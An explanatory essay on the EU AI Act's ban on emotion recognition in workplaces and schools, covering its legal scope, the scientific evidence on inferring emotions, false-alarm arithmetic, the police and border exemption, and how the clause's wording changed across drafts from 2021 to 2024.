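# Banning AI uses by setting rather than by capability

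## What a ban by setting is, and what the EU's list forbids

Under the European Union's AI Act, a call centre may not use software that scores its staff for anger from their voices, but it may use the same software on customers who call, for example to help staff deal with angry ones. The ban depends on whether the speaker works at the call centre. Both examples appear in the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which set out how the European Commission, the EU's executive body, interprets the Act.

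The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 as a regulation, a type of law that applies directly in every member state. It puts conditions on many uses of AI and forbids a few outright, which Article 5 lists as prohibited practices. The call centre that scores its staff breaks the emotion ban in Article 5(1)(f), which forbids AI that infers emotions at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons.

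The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission still expects national authorities to draw on the guidelines, and a company unsure about its own software has little other official guidance.

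### Two ways to draw the line

A setting-based ban forbids an AI use only in named places or relationships, such as work or school. Whether it applies depends on where the software runs and whom it observes, so the answer can change without any change to the code. A supermarket that uses cameras to track its employees' happiness breaks the EU's ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. The European Commission says the ban does not cover cameras used to spot customers who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as they track no employees and there are sufficient safeguards. The EU says it limited the ban to work and education because of the imbalance of power in those relationships.

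A capability threshold is a level of training compute or measured ability above which a model's developer takes on legal duties. The developer can know most of the relevant facts about the model before it has any customers. The AI Act also sets a threshold of this kind for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recounts, the Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written capability thresholds into their own safety policies. The same paper points out that all these schemes specify what developers must do as models grow more capable, but leave largely open who further down the supply chain may obtain the capability. Training a small program only to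 detect anger in a voice would take far less than 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of who bought the program.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) argues that lawmakers should usually choose what to regulate by a system's purpose and consequences. It argues that rules based on technical proxies miss systems that reach the same worrying result by another route, catch systems that nobody meant to cover, and reward developers for engineering their way around the wording. But the argument works best for AI built to do one job, where the application is clear from the start. The paper itself traces the demand for rules on models to the arrival of general-purpose systems, whose makers cannot list their eventual uses.

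A legislature decides what an AI law covers separately from whether to ban it or only regulate it. It could ban models above some level of ability, or it could require paperwork from employers who use AI on their staff. The AI Act imposes many requirements of the latter kind in the second of its four risk levels.

### The four risk levels

Recital 26 of the Act (a recital is one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede a law's articles) calls for rules whose type and content match the intensity and scope of the risk. The European Commission describes the result as four levels of risk. Article 5 forbids uses at the top level, unacceptable risk. The Act allows high-risk systems, the second level, subject to requirements such as documentation, testing and human oversight. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives software that sorts CVs or scores exams as examples. The third level carries transparency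 duties, chiefly to tell people that they are dealing with AI or its output. Everything else presents minimal or no risk, and the Act leaves it to voluntary codes of conduct.

The same product can fall under two of these four levels at once, depending on whom it is used on. Emotion recognition is a prohibited practice when a company uses it on employees. When the company uses it on customers, it is a high-risk system, because Annex III of the Act lists emotion recognition by name, and the company also owes those customers a duty of transparency. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that this overlap comes from the drafting, since Article 5 forbids practices while the chapter on high risk classifies systems.

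Most systems that fall under an exception to a ban are classed as high-risk, so an employer with a good medical reason for using AI to read workers' emotions still has requirements to meet. Data protection, employment and consumer law also continue to apply, so a system that Article 5 does not ban may still be unlawful.

The Act uses capability as its test in a separate chapter on general-purpose models, outside the four levels. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the whole Act, gives the definition, which ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. What counts as high-impact therefore changes as the most advanced models improve, while the terms "workplace" and "education institutions", which the Act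 doesn't define, don't depend on what models can do.

### The eight original bans

Article 5 prohibited eight practices when the EU adopted it. The recitals in the Council of the EU's text justify the bans together, on the grounds that these are manipulative, exploitative or controlling uses of AI that contradict values such as dignity, equality and democracy. The conditions that trigger the bans vary widely. Several involve biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data produced by technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a voice.

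| Banned practice | What triggers the ban |
|---|---|
| Distorting people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Method and effect: the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to |
| Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation | Effect: distorted behaviour, with significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it |
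| Social scoring, which rates people over time on their behaviour or personality | Effect: bad treatment in an unrelated context, or treatment out of proportion to the behaviour |
| Assessing the risk that a person will commit a crime | Purpose and method: a prediction based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Creating or expanding facial recognition databases | Method: untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or CCTV |
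| Inferring emotions | Setting: workplaces and education institutions, unless the purpose is medical or safety |
| Sorting individuals by their biometric data | Purpose: to work out someone's race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life |
| Identifying people remotely, in real time, from biometric data | Setting, user and purpose: publicly accessible spaces, for law enforcement, outside a short list of exceptions |

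Only two of the eight bans name a place. The ban on real-time identification names publicly accessible spaces, but it applies only to use for law enforcement, which the Act defines as activity by the police and similar authorities or on their behalf. It therefore doesn't cover a shop that identifies its customers in real time, even though the shop is a publicly accessible space. The emotion ban is the closest on the list to a pure setting ban, but its exception for medical and safety reasons depends on purpose. The social scoring ban partly concerns setting, since it compares the context in which the data arose with the context in which the score causes harm. However, it names no particular context and covers both public and private bodies.

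The emotion ban covers systems that "infer emotions of a natural person in the areas of workplace and education institutions". The scope of each of those terms is open to interpretation, and the Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data.

That wording does not mention harm, whereas a regulator who pursues a manipulative chatbot under the first ban in the table has to show significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. The European Commission lists four conditions for the emotion ban: someone supplies or uses an AI system, the system infers emotions, this happens in the area of work or education, and no medical or safety exception applies. An employer who meets all four has broken the law even if the scores are accurate and no worker is harmed. Violations should therefore be much easier to prove than those of the neighbouring bans. The ban also covers some uses that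 would have hurt nobody, so its justification has to rest on something other than injury in the individual case.

In 2026 the EU also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The European Commission now counts nine prohibited practices.

### Whom the bans bind, and at what moment

Seven of the eight original bans forbid placing a system on the market, putting it into service, or using it. The eighth, on real-time identification, forbids only use, so Article 5 does not stop a company from selling the equipment.

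The two parties that matter most are the provider and the deployer. The provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. In the opening example, the software company is the provider and the call centre is the deployer. A call centre that writes its own software is both. The supervisor who reads the anger scores is neither, because the European Commission treats the organisation as the deployer, not the employees who act under its control. The organisation remains responsible even if it brings in contractors to run the system.

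"Placing on the market" means making a system available in the EU for the first time, in the course of a commercial activity. This applies whether or not anyone pays for the system, and whether it is supplied through an API, as a download or on a chip inside a machine. The Act covers providers who do this whether they are based inside or outside the EU.

"Putting into service" means supplying a system for its first use, either directly to a deployer or for the supplier's own use, for its intended purpose. The intended purpose is whatever the provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation, so a sales brochure can be evidence of it. The emotion ban covers putting a system into service only "for this specific purpose". The bans on manipulation, exploitation and social scoring have no such qualifier.

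It is not entirely clear how the Act applies to software that never leaves the company that made it. The Commission counts in-house development and deployment as "putting into service". The Future of Privacy Forum finds this hard to reconcile with another article of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service. If a bank builds an emotion-scoring tool and tries it on test data, for example, it is unclear when the exemption ends.

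The Act does not define "use". The European Commission reads the term broadly, as covering any moment after a system has entered the market or gone into service, including its integration into a larger product or process. On this reading, use also includes misuse, whether or not the provider could have foreseen it. If a company licenses a voice-analysis tool under a contract that rules out monitoring staff, then monitors its staff with it, the company has broken the emotion ban and the contract is no defence.

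The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. It also places no deployer obligations on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission gives the example of an autistic person who uses emotion recognition privately. That person has no obligations under the Act, but the system's provider must still meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

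The division between provider and deployer is awkward for a setting-based ban because the provider may not know the setting in which its system will be used. An employer always knows that the voices being analysed are those of its own staff, but the provider may know only, when it sells the system, that the customer wants to analyse voices.

### When the rules began to apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 but applied in stages. The eight original bans applied from 2 February 2025. The Commission published its guidelines on them on 4 February, so companies had to obey the bans for two days without official guidance. Authorities could enforce the bans from 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply the same day. The Act's general date of application, including for the transparency duties, was 2 August 2026.

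The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026. It cites delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national oversight. Systems listed in Annex III, including those for emotion recognition, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in certain products already covered by EU safety law, such as toys and lifts, has until 2 August 2028. The same regulation added the deepfake ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

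The postponement has widened the legal gap between the call centre's two uses of the same tool. Scoring staff has been illegal since February 2025. Scoring customers has carried a transparency duty since August 2026, but the main high-risk requirements will not apply to it until December 2027. Even then, they may not cover the software the call centre already has. Under the transitional rules reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a high-risk system on the market before that date must meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly. Older systems meant for public authorities must instead comply by August 2030. The Article 5 bans have no such exception for older systems.

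## Justifying the ban: the evidence on emotion inference at work and school

Recital 44 of the AI Act gives two reasons for the ban on emotion inference. The first, according to the European Commission's *Recital 44* page, is "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of AI that infers emotions, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person varies from one occasion to the next. According to the recital, such systems may therefore discriminate. The second reason is the imbalance of power at work and in education, which, combined with the intrusiveness of the systems, could lead to unfavourable treatment of individuals or whole groups.

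Taken alone, the accuracy and power arguments would justify different bans. If software cannot detect what an employee feels, it cannot detect what a shopper or a suspect feels either, so a ban based on accuracy should apply in every setting and lapse if the software becomes accurate enough. The power argument supports a ban only where people cannot easily refuse, however accurate the software is. The EU's ban covers only work and education, as the power argument would suggest, although accuracy comes first in the recital. If the software keeps improving, the ban will have to be justified by the power argument.

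### What a face reveals

The recital lists three shortcomings of emotion recognition: "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) had named the same three in almost the same words in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, five years before the Act. They reviewed evidence on whether a face shows which of six emotions a person is feeling: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. The review covered more than 1,000 findings, according to *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, a summary by APS, the psychologists' association that publishes the journal in which the review appeared.

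Inferring anger from a scowl means reasoning backwards, from the face to the feeling. This works only if angry people scowl often (reliability) and people who are not angry rarely scowl (specificity). Both patterns must also hold outside the laboratory and in other cultures (generalisability). Researchers also need a way to confirm that the scowling person was angry, but Barrett and colleagues found that studies almost never address this.

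Reliability was weak. The review cites an analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, in which people made the expected face in about 19% of emotional events, ranging from 15% to 25% depending on the emotion. Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies report how often people make the face without the emotion. Studies of judo fighters illustrate both problems. In one study, only 8 of 55 winning fighters showed a smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes, which psychologists long took as a sign of real happiness. In another, 25 of 119 did. Whether a fighter was interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than how happy the fighter reported being.

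People match the textbook faces much better when asked to pose an emotion, so software that does well on posed photographs may do worse on people at their desks. Even professional actors vary. The 2021 study *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* found that actors responding to detailed scenarios made moderately consistent and distinctive faces for only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise).

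Barrett and colleagues reported that people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but not often enough for a scowl to be a reliable sign of anger. APS also summarises a separate reply in the same journal by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and two other psychologists, who wrote that most scientists agree expressions are meaningful, even if they don't neatly match six emotions. They proposed measuring the voice, head and body as well.

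Two large studies have since strengthened their side. For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, tens of thousands of people in six countries mimicked expressions and reported what these meant to them. The study found 28 dimensions of expression, whose meanings were 63% the same across the countries. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* used 45,231 videos of people's reactions and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. These findings make the recital's concern about culture look somewhat overstated. But a pattern that holds across thousands of people can still leave a lot of doubt about what a particular employee is feeling at a particular moment.

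### What newer models can do

AI has changed a great deal since 2019. *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 11,072 photographs of faces to test 20 models that handle both images and text. Newer models have already replaced these. The best model tested picked the right emotion 61.6% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing. Most models recognised happiness well but almost always missed contempt.

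The tests themselves caused some of the poor scores. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) re-ran a benchmark of 2,500 computer-generated portraits, which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. The original instructions required exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected only three had to add 22 more. Hallmen and colleagues instead asked one yes/no question per emotion and recorded the probability the model gave to "yes". They scored agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the five emotions the experts agreed about most, agreement was 0.468 between two experts and averaged 0.553 between the eleven models and individual experts. Every model agreed with individual experts more than a second expert did.

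General models can judge displayed expressions of those five emotions about as well as a trained person can. The gain was smaller and less consistent on photographs of real people posing, and agreement among the experts on the other 35 emotions was only 0.163. The experts were also rating what a face displays, and because a generated portrait doesn't show a real person, there were no feelings to check their ratings against.

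An employer who wants to know what staff feel needs software that has been tested against people's own reports. El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested speech and language models this way in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*. On unscripted monologues, a speech model's estimates of how calm or excited the speakers were agreed moderately with listeners' ratings, at 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but agreement with the speakers' own ratings was only 0.03. Most models agreed better with speakers' own ratings of how positive or negative they felt, at around 0.3.

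That figure rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 when the speaker talked about something of great personal significance, and on the monologues it fell close to zero when the subject mattered little. If this carries over to work, such software would be much less accurate on a routine sales call than on a conversation about a divorce, the kind of conversation most people would least want their employer to hear.

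Voice analysis also has a problem with people who hide their feelings, as many jobs require. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) recorded up to 91% accuracy on acted sentences whose words made the emotion obvious. Errors became more likely when tone and words conflicted, in both acted and spontaneous speech. A call-centre worker's tone and words conflict in this way when they wearily say "happy to help".

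Concentration causes similar trouble for face analysis. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people talked with a robot. They often looked serious even when they felt good, which caused errors in the face analysis. A language model that analysed their words did better. The study was small, but people also concentrate at work and in exams. On the Commission's reading, the ban covers inferences from faces and voices but not from text alone, so in this test it would have applied to the face software but not to the language model that outperformed it.

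The scientific objection to inferring emotions still holds for what people feel, particularly when they have reason to hide it, but it has become much weaker for what they display.

### Who bears the errors

An average accuracy score can hide large differences between groups. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, tested emotion models on tweets from Los Angeles, some in African American Vernacular English. For tweets with many features of the dialect, they took the correct answer only from African American annotators who speak it. Among tweets that contained no anger, SpanEmo, a popular model, wrongly found it in 25% of those in General American English and 60% of those in the African American dialect. Profanity influenced the models more than the annotators who spoke the dialect.

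Only three annotators from that group supplied the labels, and the study covered written text, which the Commission places outside the ban. Still, voice and face software is also trained on examples labelled by people, so it could pick up the same kind of error. Training images can also carry stereotypes. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026) examined a very large image collection and found weak but consistent links between men and anger, and women and happiness.

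Developers can reduce such differences. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt the face-reading software from an art installation to meet a certification scheme's criteria for reliability and fairness. The new version was more accurate and treated demographic groups more evenly. If bias were the only reason for the ban, a company with a product like this would have a fair claim to an exemption.

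### Why 95% accuracy may not be enough

Even an unbiased tool can produce mostly false alarms when the condition it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees are distressed, and a tool is right about 80% of them and 80% of the others. It flags 40 of the 50 distressed employees, but also 190 of the other 950. If a manager receives the list of 230 names, about five in six will be false alarms.

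| Accuracy for both groups | Employees flagged | Distressed and flagged | Distressed but missed | Share of flagged employees who are distressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 230 | 40 | 10 | 17% |
| 95% | 95 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50% |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% |

At 95% accuracy, the tool misses almost no distressed employees, and false alarms fall by three quarters. But an employee it flags is still no more likely to be distressed than not. For nine in ten flags to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about one in 180 employees who are not distressed. (The counts include half-people because they are averages.)

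The result also depends on how common distress is in the workplace. If 200 of the 1,000 were distressed, the 80% tool would flag 160 of them and 160 others, so half its flags would be right. But frequent use would wrongly flag more people. If the 95% tool ran every day and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag about 215 people at least once in a five-day week.

A seller who claims a tool is "95% accurate" would also need to explain what its answers were compared with. Barrett and colleagues point out that every experiment on emotion relies on human judgement to decide when an emotion is present. A tool could agree with outside observers 95% of the time but agree much less often with what employees would say about themselves.

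### What remains if the software is right

Even a perfectly accurate system would give the manager a list of 50 distressed people. Everyone on it could still object that someone who controls their pay and promotion now knows something they had kept private.

*EU law and emotion data* (Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) describes several harms of this kind. People build trust by choosing whom to show their feelings to, and software takes away that choice. Those who feel watched and classified may speak less freely. If the data revealed a mood disorder, an employer could use it in decisions about the person's job, and better software would make this more likely.

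Employees' consent means less when their employer can dismiss them, so it is a weaker alternative to a ban. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* describes employment as an inherently unequal relationship in which emotion recognition could violate workers' rights to data protection and to health and safety at work. Pupils are in a similar position when the school that grades them asks for their consent.

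Data protection law also leaves a gap. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga explain that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives extra protection to listed categories of sensitive data, which do not include emotions. Heart rate is covered as health data, but a face or voice gets the extra protection only when someone uses it to identify a person. A company that measures stress from employees' pulses therefore faces stricter rules than one that measures it from their voices.

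The power argument also has a weakness, since recital 44 offers no evidence for it. The recital predicts that employers and schools could treat people badly but cites none that have. Another objection is that supervisors have always noticed when someone looks upset, and no law forbids it. The best answer is that software can watch everyone all day and keep a record, which no supervisor can do. That makes the prediction plausible, but evidence from monitored workers, for instance on whether they hide their feelings or lose promotions, would strengthen it.

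### The case against a ban

Early help for people in distress is the strongest reason to allow these tools. El-Tawil and colleagues want models that predict how people feel because such models could help to assess symptoms and guide treatment. In the example above, even the 80% tool finds 40 of the 50 distressed employees. If every flagged person received a private offer of counselling, the 190 unnecessary offers would do little harm, but sending the list to supervisors could do a great deal. The employer decides how to use the list, and can change that decision once the system is running. The employer could also offer counselling to all 1,000 employees without any software, though some people who need help would not come forward. The Act's medical and safety exception may meet part of this objection to the ban.

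The ban is harder to justify for training. A trainee teacher or call handler may want to know whether they sound irritated, whatever they actually feel. Models are now fairly good at judging some emotional displays, so the accuracy argument has little force here. The power argument still applies if an assessor sees the scores, but it is much weaker against a tool that reports only to the trainee.

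Accessibility raises a different problem. Some autistic people might like help reading their colleagues' expressions, but those colleagues may not want a tool to analyse them. They have more room to object to a co-worker than to an employer, so the power argument is weaker here as well. The accuracy argument is stronger. Barrett and colleagues report that lessons in recognising standard expressions do not carry over well to autistic people's everyday lives, and a device that relies on the same expressions might help just as little.

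A legislature could also require certification instead of banning the technology, and the work of Autischer and colleagues suggests that certification can improve a product. But they examined only two of their scheme's six dimensions, reliability and fairness, and neither gives an employee a way to refuse. Certification therefore answers the argument about accuracy much better than the argument about power.

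### Why police and border guards may use it

The negotiations over the Act left police and border guards outside the ban. The accuracy argument cannot explain this, since emotions are no easier to infer from a face at a border than at work. *In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) calls the result a dangerous reversal of the precautionary principle, under which doubt about a technology's safety is a reason to restrict it. The recital expresses serious doubt about the whole technology, but the Act bans it in only a few situations.

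The power argument does not explain why the ban leaves out borders either. An employee can look for another job, whereas a traveller who refuses a border check may be denied entry. Marda and Jakubowska, writing for the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi while the Act was still a proposal, cited iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded project that tried to detect lying from travellers' faces. In 2024, Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition?* reported the same concern from an anonymous writer who claimed to be an EU civil servant. Extending the ban to borders might not have stopped such a project, because, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes, the ban covers emotions but seems to leave out intentions, although the recital mentions both.

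False alarms could be an even bigger problem at a border, where the people guards are looking for may be very rare. If 100 of 100,000 travellers were lying, a tool with 95% accuracy would flag 95 of them along with 4,995 honest people, so fewer than 2% of the people it flagged would be lying. Accurate readings could also mislead guards. Häuselmann and Fosch-Villaronga warn that members of marginalised groups may find border and security checks more stressful than others do. If so, even a tool that measured stress perfectly would flag them more often, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

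Defenders of the exemption can point out that these systems still count as high-risk, so they will need testing and human oversight. They can also argue that security may justify intrusions that meeting a sales target does not. But if these safeguards can make the technology reliable enough for the police, they could do the same for employers, and the accuracy argument for the workplace ban fails. Otherwise, the police should not rely on it either.

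## Wording the ban: the successive drafts from 2021 to 2024

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, contained no ban on emotion recognition. Two years later the European Parliament wrote one that covered police and border guards as well as employers and schools. In the negotiations that followed, negotiators removed police and border guards from the ban and added exceptions for medical and safety reasons. At one point the member states wanted to ban only the use of emotion recognition software, not its sale.

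### A request for a general ban

As García Majado recounts in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, the Commission proposed banning subliminal manipulation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some real-time identification by police. It classed polygraphs and emotion-detection tools used by police or border authorities as high-risk. Because the proposal did not ban emotion detection, the drafters did not have to decide what such a ban would cover, but a call centre could still score its staff for anger if it followed any other applicable rules.

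Two data protection bodies asked for much more in June 2021. The European Data Protection Board brings together national regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor oversees the EU's own institutions. Their *Joint Opinion 5/2021* calls using AI to infer emotions "highly undesirable" and recommends banning it everywhere, except for specified health or research purposes with safeguards. Its example of a health purpose is a patient for whom emotion recognition is important.

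One advantage of a general ban is that nobody needs to decide what counts as a workplace. It also fits the scientific objection, which applies equally in every setting. But every use worth keeping must then fall under an exception. A private coaching tool for a trainee teacher would have been illegal, and the maker of an alarm for drowsy drivers would have had to argue that the alarm served health or that drowsiness is not an emotion.

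The two bodies also wanted to ban AI systems "whose scientific validity is not proven", for public authorities and private companies alike, and gave the polygraph as an example. Such a rule would have covered a lie detector at a border. Unlike a ban by setting, it would have stopped applying to any system whose makers could prove that it worked. The two bodies also warned that the many conditions attached to the bans in the Commission's draft could make those bans "meaningless in practice".

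The Council, where member state governments negotiate and vote on EU laws, settled its position in December 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) lists the joint opinion among those the Council had received, so the governments knew of the request. They did not adopt it, and García Majado notes that the Council amended the existing bans but added none.

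On emotion recognition, the Council's text instead emphasised that users must inform the people exposed to it. An employee would have learned that software was scoring them, but the Act would not have banned the practice. The Council also excluded systems used solely for research and development from the whole Act, which made a research exception to any later ban on emotion recognition less necessary.

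### Parliament's ban in four settings

Parliament adopted its version on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The ban on emotion recognition was already in the text that two committees had approved before the vote, as Computer Weekly reported at the time.

The clause in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) forbids placing on the market, putting into service or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education institutions. The quoted words match the joint opinion's exactly. Parliament may have borrowed them, though this is not stated in its text.

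The clause had no exceptions. Parliament was almost certainly aware of medical uses, because the same set of amendments exempted approved therapeutic uses, with informed consent, from its bans on manipulation and biometric categorisation. A ban without exceptions is easy to apply because a regulator need not examine an employer's reasons. But a hospital is also a workplace, and the clause did not limit the ban to software that infers employees' emotions. Read literally, it could have stopped a hospital from using such software on its patients.

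Parliament's ban covered only four settings, so it was narrower than the one proposed in the joint opinion. Shops, advertisers and carmakers could go on inferring emotions, and the drafters no longer had to anticipate every harmless use. Parliament justified the list in a recital almost entirely on scientific grounds, writing that problems of reliability, and so major risks of abuse, "may especially arise" in the four settings. It did not explain why software would be less reliable at a border than in a shop, and it did not mention the imbalance of power that now appears in recital 44.

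### How the trilogue worked

A trilogue is a closed negotiation in which Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the text of an EU law. The first political trilogue on the AI Act took place on the day of Parliament's vote. By October the negotiators had agreed on many of the less controversial parts, but not the bans.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note dated 17 October, shows how negotiators approached the wording of the ban. Spain, which then held the Council's rotating presidency, wrote the note for the other governments' ambassadors a week before the fourth trilogue.

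For a topic close to agreement, the note sets out the draft in a table, with a row for each provision and columns for the Commission's text, Parliament's, the Council's and the presidency's compromise. Officials working this way tend to keep one side's sentence and add or remove parts, because every change needs the other side's consent.

The bans had not reached that stage. For them the note contains only "landing zones", which describe possible deals without legal wording. The politicians were to agree on the substance first, and the presidency planned to discuss the landing zones with Parliament on 24 October. Officials would then have about six weeks to draft matching clauses before the next trilogue, planned for 6 December, and the presidency would ask the ambassadors for a new mandate before that meeting.

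The presidency also presented the bans as a package. Governments would accept fewer new bans than Parliament wanted, uses dropped from the list would become high-risk, and the EU might add some monitoring of its own. The presidency suggested accepting Parliament's ban on scraping face images and cutting the list of crimes for which police could use real-time identification from 32 to 16. In return, it wanted to keep most of the Council's exceptions for law enforcement, including one from the duty to tell people about emotion recognition.

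For the emotion ban, the note gives two options:

- **Four settings:** a limited ban on specific uses in all of Parliament's settings. In exchange, the law would have to exclude the screening of crowds and exempt "authorised medical and safety reasons", including the detection of fatigue and drowsiness, as well as "possibly beneficial" uses.
- **Two settings:** a limited ban on specific uses at work and in education only. Emotion recognition by police and border authorities would stay high-risk, as the Council had wanted.

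The note is an attempt to find a position that both sides could accept. It does not discuss whether the software works, or why an employee needs more protection than a traveller. The negotiators reached the final list of settings by bargaining and then had to fit reasons to it, which helps to explain why recital 44 justifies the list so weakly.

### What the Council proposed in December

Henning made the Council's wording for the decisive trilogue public by printing it in full in *Die Wunschliste der Mitgliedstaaten* ("The member states' wish list") on the German news site Netzpolitik. The emotion clause bans only "the use" of AI to infer emotions at work and in education. It exempts systems meant for medical or safety reasons.

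This wording combines the narrower parts of both October options. The presidency had listed the medical and safety exceptions as a condition of banning emotion recognition in four settings, but in December the Council asked for the same exceptions to a ban in two settings.

Parliament kept some of what it had sought. The clause covers all inference of emotions at work and in education, whereas both October options would have covered only specific uses. It also no longer contains the open-ended exception for beneficial uses. The paper lists emotion recognition in general as high-risk, so the requirements would also apply to a shop that analyses its customers' emotions. The Commission's original draft had listed only police and border uses as high-risk.

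The word "authorised" had also gone. An exception for authorised medical reasons suggests that somebody has to approve the use. Without that word, the exception is simpler for employers who have a good reason, but also easier to claim for employers who don't.

The cuts left some awkward wording. Parliament had written "in the areas of law enforcement, border management, in workplace and education institutions". With the first two settings removed, the phrase became "in the areas of workplace and education institutions". The word "areas" suits law enforcement much better than a workplace, and it may remain only because nobody revised the sentence. A court deciding how far the "area" of a workplace extends, for instance to a job interview or an employee's home, could give weight to a word that the drafters may not have meant to keep.

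The wording of the exception is even odder. It covers a medical or safety system only if the system's use is meant to be put "in place or into the market" for that purpose. But companies put systems on the market, not uses, and the Council's clause did not regulate the market. The exception also does not specify whether the seller's or the employer's intention counts.

### Use alone, or supply as well

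The Council's clause banned only the use of the software, which made the employer alone responsible for complying. This had an advantage, because the employer, unlike the seller, always knows whose emotions the software is inferring. But a company could then have openly advertised a mood monitor for offices, and regulators would have had to pursue its customers one at a time.

The Council did not take this approach to every ban. In the same paper, the ban on scraping face images covers placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, whereas the bans on emotion inference, biometric categorisation and predictive policing cover use only. The paper does not explain the difference, but one possible reason is that tools built for untargeted scraping would have few lawful buyers left, while emotion recognition tools would still have many.

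Supply was back in the clause within about two months. It appears in Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI practices* (2023), a law firm summary last updated in February 2024. Henning reports that Parliament's negotiators answered the Council's list with counter-demands for more bans, and that specialists from the three institutions still had to write the text after the political deal. Supply could have returned at either point.

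The restored version differs slightly from Parliament's. It forbids putting a system into service only "for this specific purpose", a phrase that appears in neither Parliament's clause nor the Council's. The phrase protects a supplier whose general voice-analysis tool is later used in an office, but it also means a regulator has to show what the supplier intended the tool for. On a strict reading, the phrase qualifies only "putting into service", so the same protection does not extend to "placing on the market".

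The clause had only small stylistic changes after February 2024. The EU's Official Journal published the adopted text, *Article 5* (2024), on 12 July 2024.

| Stage | Settings covered | Acts covered | Exceptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | No emotion ban | None | None needed | García Majado |
| Data protection bodies' opinion, June 2021 | All | Use | Health or research, with safeguards | EDPB and EDPS |
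| Council position, December 2022 | No emotion ban | None | None needed | García Majado |
| Parliament's text, June 2023 | Police, borders, work, education | Placing on the market, putting into service, use | None | European Parliament |
| Council trilogue paper, December 2023 | Work, education | Use | Medical or safety reasons | Henning |
| Adopted text, 2024 | Work, education | Placing on the market, putting into service "for this specific purpose", use | Medical or safety reasons | *Article 5* |

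The recital changed along with the clause. The adopted version keeps Parliament's three scientific objections but replaces the sentence that tied unreliability to the four settings with a reference to the imbalance of power at work and in education. That is a better reason for singling out those two settings than Parliament gave for its four. But García Majado finds the imbalance even greater in migration and law enforcement, the two settings the negotiators removed.

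### The words the ban leaves out

The drafters could have used the Act's own definition of an emotion recognition system. Recital 18 describes it as a system that identifies or infers "emotions or intentions of natural persons on the basis of their biometric data". The ban omits the words "intentions" and "biometric".

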